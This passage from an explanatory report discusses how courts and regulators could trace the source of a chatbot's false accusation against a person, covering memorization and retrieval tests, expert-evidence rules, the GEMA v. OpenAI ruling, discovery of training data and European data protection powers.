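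Running the question without any retrieval gives a broader comparison. If the accusation appears in 40 of 50 runs with the original pages and in 1 of 50 without them, the pages contributed to it. They may not contain the accusation, though, because articles that Bernklau wrote could produce the same result. If the accusation appears just as often without the pages, the model can generate it without them, either from memory or by inventing it. The pages could still be a source, since a model may have learned a claim in training and then read it again on the web.

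Tests of a model's hidden states also have trouble when an answer is in both the supplied text and the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell which of the two an answer came from. When a model had the answer in memory and received unrelated passages, the probes classified 92 percent of its answers as coming from memory. When the answer was in both the passage and the model's memory, they classified 87.1 percent as coming from the passage. A company that used such a probe to trace an accusation to a website might therefore be right, even though its model had also memorized the accusation.

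Most outsiders can't compute these scores. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that ContextCite needs the model's full probabilities for each token, which is why its researchers ran that method on their own machine. They also used a measure that needs only text, comparing the meaning of the answers before and after removing part of the context. Someone checking an accusation would also need to read the answers, because "convicted" could change to "acquitted" and the two answers might still score as nearly the same in meaning.

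### When the record is incomplete

If the operator has deleted the fetched passages, an investigator can still compare the answer with the pages it linked, using old versions of Wikipedia pages or a web archive. This can show that a citation was wrong, but not that the claim had no source on the web, because the system may have read a page it didn't link. The same limit applies to both Keene and Wolf River unless Google kept the passages and produces them.

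A rerun on Google's current system would test a different model, with a different search index and probably different instructions. Wolf River's first Overview dates from September 2024 and Keene's from May 2025, both before Google moved to Gemini 3. Errors in Oumi's test fell from 15 to 9 percent between the two models, so a false answer may well disappear without anyone correcting it. If it reappears, the new model may have gotten it from text about the lawsuit.

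Even a perfect copy of the old system might not repeat the accusation, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Repeated runs can only show how often the system produces the accusation under given conditions. If it appears in 3 of 1,000 runs, the system could have produced it, and the user happened to get a rare answer. If it appears in none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

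A screenshot preserves the least, because it normally shows the question, the answer and perhaps some links, but not the passages, the search queries or the model version. Someone may also have cropped or edited it. A search URL preserves the words typed, but opening it later starts a new search. In *Keene*, the parties disagree even about what was on the screen. Google says every AI Overview carries a warning about mistakes, but Keene says his lawyers saw none in their test searches. Those searches, like any later search, cannot show what appeared in May 2025.

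## What could a court or regulator rely on?

If a company kept the pages its system read, a judge can compare those pages with the accusation without much technical help. The other methods need an expert witness, and the judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) reported that most American suits over AI accusations had ended in dismissal or settlement, often before any substantive ruling. The best guidance therefore comes from the general rules of evidence and from copyright cases.

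### Expert evidence and the civil standard of proof

Federal courts in the United States apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving reliability for the jury to weigh.

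*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, lists factors that help a judge assess a method, including whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the scientific community accepts it. No single factor is decisive. State courts have their own rules, and Minnesota, where Wolf River Electric is suing Google, requires general acceptance for a new scientific method.

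A judge can admit a reliable test even if it proves very little. The jury then weighs it with the other evidence and, in most civil disputes, decides whether a fact is more likely true than not. Public figures must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a higher standard.

When an accusation has several possible origins, the outcome can depend on how the lawyers frame the question. Suppose the evidence rules out the user and the web as sources, and leaves a 40 percent probability that the model memorized the accusation, 35 percent that it invented it and 25 percent that it recombined real details. No single origin is more likely than not. But there is a 60 percent probability that no training text made the accusation, so a company that has to prove somebody else supplied it would lose. A plaintiff who set out to prove pure invention would lose on the same evidence.

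### Which methods have an error rate for one accusation?

Most of the published error rates come from encyclopedia passages, trivia questions or books. For a single accusation against a private person, an expert could say roughly this:

| Method | Error rate the expert could state | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training corpus | How often the search misses exact copies and test paraphrases | The expert can search the whole corpus |
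| Extraction with matched controls | How often unseen text passes | The model repeats a long passage, and the controls are truly comparable |
| Membership inference | How often unseen text passes | Someone has trained a comparison model without the text |
| A random marker | An exact upper limit on false positives | The publisher added the marker before training |
| Swapping names | The name's rank among the others, but not how often inventions pass | Someone has tried the test on accusations known to be invented |
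| Steady answers and internal signals | None for origin, because the published rates concern errors | Someone has tried them on accusations of known origin |
| Influence functions | None for claims without a source | Someone has tried them on invented accusations |

Rule 702's last requirement, that the expert apply the method reliably to the case, will be the hardest to meet. An expert who cites a 1 percent false-positive rate measured on Wikipedia passages has to explain why the same rate holds for a rumour about a bookkeeper.

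The expert also has to define what it means for a text to be absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues, in their critique of membership inference, point out that "not trained on this text" is ambiguous if the model trained on a near-copy. They make it precise by imagining that the developer has collected the text and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. In a defamation case, the coin flip would have to determine whether the developer deletes every text that makes the accusation, including paraphrases and translations. Otherwise the error rate applies only to one web page, not to the accusation.

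When a chatbot makes a short accusation in its own words, searching the complete corpus is the only method in the table with an error rate that an expert could realistically measure and defend. The jury can also read any passages the search finds. Extraction can be stronger evidence of memorization, but only in the unusual case where the model repeats a long passage that includes the accusation.

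### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers AI tools that an expert relies on. It does not clearly cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, so the committee drafted Rule 707 to cover it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026.

Courts do not have to apply proposed Rule 707 now, and perhaps they never will. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It revised the draft and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, and Law360's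 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

The revised draft would extend Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The party would normally still need an expert to explain how the system produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note suggests that judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the other side can access it. A judge could usefully ask the same questions of an expert who presents influence scores under Rule 702.

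The hearsay rule would hardly affect the accusation, because a plaintiff presents it to show what the chatbot told people, not to prove that it is true. The rule would matter more for a chatbot's explanation of where it got the accusation, and for the supposed admission of bias in *Starbuck*, because these help a plaintiff only if they are true.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a similar example in an abstract that Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*. He says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. In his title, Bellin proposes a "hearsay solution", which would draw on the limits on repeating out-of-court statements as evidence. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin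 and the committee agree that there is a gap, and until someone closes it, a judge would have to rely on more general rules, such as the power to exclude evidence likely to mislead a jury.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI*

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that a commercial chatbot had memorized particular texts. It ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, in a copyright suit against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The official text is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

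GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. They used GPT-4 and customized assistants based on GPT-4o. The chatbot did not search the web, which ruled out retrieval. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data.

The judges compared the answers with the original lyrics. According to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025), they reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They found that the models contained the lyrics even though ChatGPT had returned altered versions, and they did not require GEMA to identify a separate record of each song in the weights. German judges must be convinced that a disputed fact is true, so the finding met a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" test for most American civil claims.

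OpenAI argued that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store particular texts. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers by trying prompts repeatedly and by telling the customized assistants that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. The judges accepted that a user who provokes an output can become responsible for it, but held that GEMA's prompts were too simple for that.

The instruction about expertise contained no lyrics, so the matching words could not have come from it. A similar instruction would be much more dangerous in a test of an accusation, because a chatbot told that it knows everyone's criminal record may well invent a conviction for Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, and there would be no original text to check it against.

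The judgment is also a weak precedent for her case because OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, whereas the main question about an accusation is usually whether a training text exists. The accusation against her is also shorter than the fragments the court considered. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticizes the court for inferring copying from fragments as short as 25 words. "Ilse Vörnhagen was convicted of embezzling from a children's charity" has ten, and most of them could appear in a report about anyone.

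One passage in the judgment could mislead a later court. It records as undisputed between the parties that researchers can determine whether an output is memorized without seeing the training data, by combining measures such as perplexity (how improbable a text is under the model) and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words). These measures may help with a long song lyric, but not with an accusation that the model invented and repeats as confidently as a fact.

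GEMA also made a claim closer to defamation, arguing that presenting garbled lyrics as the work of real songwriters was a false statement about them and violated their personality rights. The judges dismissed this claim even though GEMA had proved memorization.

The appeal was still open before the Higher Regional Court in Munich on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a music news report. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* suggests that OpenAI could invoke a copyright exception for works included incidentally in other material. If that argument succeeded, the court could overturn the ruling but leave the finding of memorization in place.

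The same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno in July 2026, though that judgment isn't final either. Suno denied copying songs directly but conceded that it had used some of them, including "Forever Young", during development. As in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company admitted a fact that outsiders would have struggled to prove with statistics.

Judges should not treat a failed extraction test as proof that a text was absent from a model's training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US copyright suit decided in June 2025, Meta had trained its Llama models on the plaintiffs' books. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, an expert got no more than about 50 words from any one book.

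### Inspecting data and preserving logs in American lawsuits

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial. Copyright plaintiffs have used this power to examine training data. In a suit by book authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts inspect data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access.

*The New York Times* and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines the company provided. In November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original file names and folders, which the lawyers needed to show where the articles had been used. OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had asked it to make to the machine. Anyone who inspects a corpus should keep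 a separate copy of every query and result.

The newspapers' case also produced the best-known order to preserve chatbot logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete. The general obligation ended that September. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

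A sample of anonymized chats would be almost useless to Vörnhagen, because she needs to find her name in them. She would have to ask for the logs that mention her, and the court would have to protect the other users another way, perhaps by letting only a neutral expert read the logs.

Her request for training data would be narrower than the newspapers' request, which covered huge numbers of articles. A company can scan its corpus once for a few spellings of a rare name without building an expensive permanent search index. But she would be looking for an accusation in any wording and any language, while the newspapers know the exact text they want to find. Federal rules also limit such requests to what is proportionate to the case, and a claim worth $50,000 will not justify the same search as one worth billions.

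A company's duty to preserve evidence generally begins once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so Vörnhagen should send a written demand as soon as possible. If the company then carelessly loses electronic records, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to her case. If it destroys the records to keep them from her, the judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company. If a company disobeys an order to produce evidence, a judge can also treat a disputed fact as established.

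### What European regulators can demand

Holmen could not search OpenAI's records, but a data protection authority can demand access to them. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, it can order a company to provide information, audit the company, and obtain access to personal data, premises and equipment. A company that refuses access can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An authority can therefore order a scan for a name even if the records are not indexed by person.

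The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 gives regulators a reason to use these powers. The board treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. The assessment includes the developer's documentation and the model's resistance to known attacks, such as membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training text. If the documentation doesn't show that the protective measures work, the authority can find that the company has failed to demonstrate compliance.

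Under the board's approach, uncertainty counts against the developer, whereas in an American court it counts against whichever side has the burden of proof. That approach is weak if a regulator relies too heavily on failed extraction attempts. A developer could show that a thousand attempts had failed even though the model had learned the accusation and could state it in other words.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken an opposing position in a July 2024 discussion paper. The paper argues that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and leaves only statistical relationships between them. It adds that personal details in an answer don't prove memorization, since the answer can match the training data by coincidence. On this view, people can demand the correction or deletion of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights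 over the model itself.

The point about coincidence is much stronger for short details than for long passages. The Munich judges rejected a related argument when they held that a model can contain lyrics even if training has broken them down into parameters. This was a copyright ruling, so it does not decide what counts as personal data.

If an accusation is invented, a regulator could stop the output, and this practical remedy is much the same whether the regulator follows the board or the Hamburg commissioner. The two differ most over memorized accusations. A regulator who follows the board could order changes to the model or its training data, while the Hamburg paper offers no basis for treating the weights as a record about the person.

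The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when it began. Developers use the European Commission's template to name large public datasets, describe their use of licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the websites they scraped most heavily. For most companies, these are the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content collected.

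Nobody can look up an individual page in such a summary. If a post on a small forum accused Vörnhagen, the forum's domain would probably be among the 90 percent that the developer doesn't have to list. Finding the forum on the list would show that the developer had collected text from it, but not that the text included the post. The summary is mainly useful for deciding which sources to ask about in a more detailed request.

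### The annulled Italian fine

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns which country's authority had the power to decide the case.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish authority recognized the Dublin company as OpenAI's establishment in Europe. The Garante sent the investigation of continuing infringements to Ireland but kept the investigation of those it considered complete before that date. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had committed the alleged infringements,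 according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026).

The decision would have been little help to Vörnhagen even if it had stood. It concerned a data breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier order to run an information campaign. The Garante made no finding about the accuracy of ChatGPT's statements about people, so it did not need to establish where any false statement came from.

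Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final enforcement decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. The paper also gives examples of regulators getting results without a lasting fine. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age verification system. The Irish authority could use similar pressure to get a corpus searched. The Rome ruling does not bind other countries, but it makes it riskier for another national authority to decide against OpenAI alone, so people in Holmen's position depend heavily on the Irish authority.

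### An order of inquiry for one statement

Suppose Vörnhagen disputes the statement that a court convicted her of embezzling from a children's charity. Investigators should start with the evidence that disappears fastest and leave the methods that are hardest to interpret until last.

| Step | Who can do it | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the record | The user can save the chat, but only the developer can preserve its logs and the model version | Ask a court for a preservation order, or complain to a regulator |
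| Check retrieval | The developer, or an expert with its logs | Compare the answer with the linked pages, which cannot rule out other pages |
| Search the corpus | The developer, a regulator or a court-approved expert, and anyone if the corpus is public | Search the web as a poor substitute, and seek an order or sanctions |
| Run controlled tests | Anyone who can use the same version, though some tests need log-probabilities or weights | Use tests that need only text, if the version is still available |
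| Use attribution to find leads | The developer, or an expert with the weights and the corpus | Leave it out |

The preservation demand should cover the model's weights as well as the conversation. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, five months before the hearing in the GEMA case. GEMA had screenshots of the answers, but by the hearing nobody could repeat its questions to that version in the public chatbot. Vörnhagen should also ask the developer to keep the training corpus and the attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning.

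If the fetched pages contain the accusation, rerunning the question without them can show whether they affected the answer, and there would usually be little reason to search a corpus of trillions of tokens. If the pages, the user's messages and the stored memories contain nothing relevant, the next step is to search the corpus.

That search has to cover post-training data and licensed material, as well as the spelling variants, translations and similar crimes described earlier. A neutral expert could run it under a confidentiality order, so that Vörnhagen gets the relevant passages and the developer doesn't have to reveal the rest of its data. The expert should also report how many test paraphrases the search found.

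The controlled tests can help if the search leaves real doubt. Both sides should agree on the prompts, the comparison names and the threshold before anyone sees a result. If they can't agree, each side's expert can test the same preserved model, and the judge can compare the records.

A court or regulator should turn to attribution last, and only to find leads. If an influence function ranks an unfamiliar document first, somebody should read it. If it contains an accusation against Vörnhagen, the jury should see the document itself rather than its influence score.

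A refusal at the third step can change the result. Suppose the odds of memorization start even, and a search of the whole corpus would find a memorized accusation 80 percent of the time. An empty result cuts the odds to 0.2, a probability of about 17 percent. If a name-swap test then gives a result that is three times as probable for memorized accusations as for others (an illustrative figure), the odds rise to 0.6, a probability of 38 percent.

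If the developer withholds a licensed newspaper archive, the search might find only half of memorized accusations. The same empty result would then cut the odds of memorization to 0.5, and the same test would raise them to 1.5, a probability of 60 percent. A company that claims immunity because someone else wrote the accusation would now win that point, when it would have lost had it opened the archive. The judge should therefore order access to the archive or refuse to count the gap in the company's favour.
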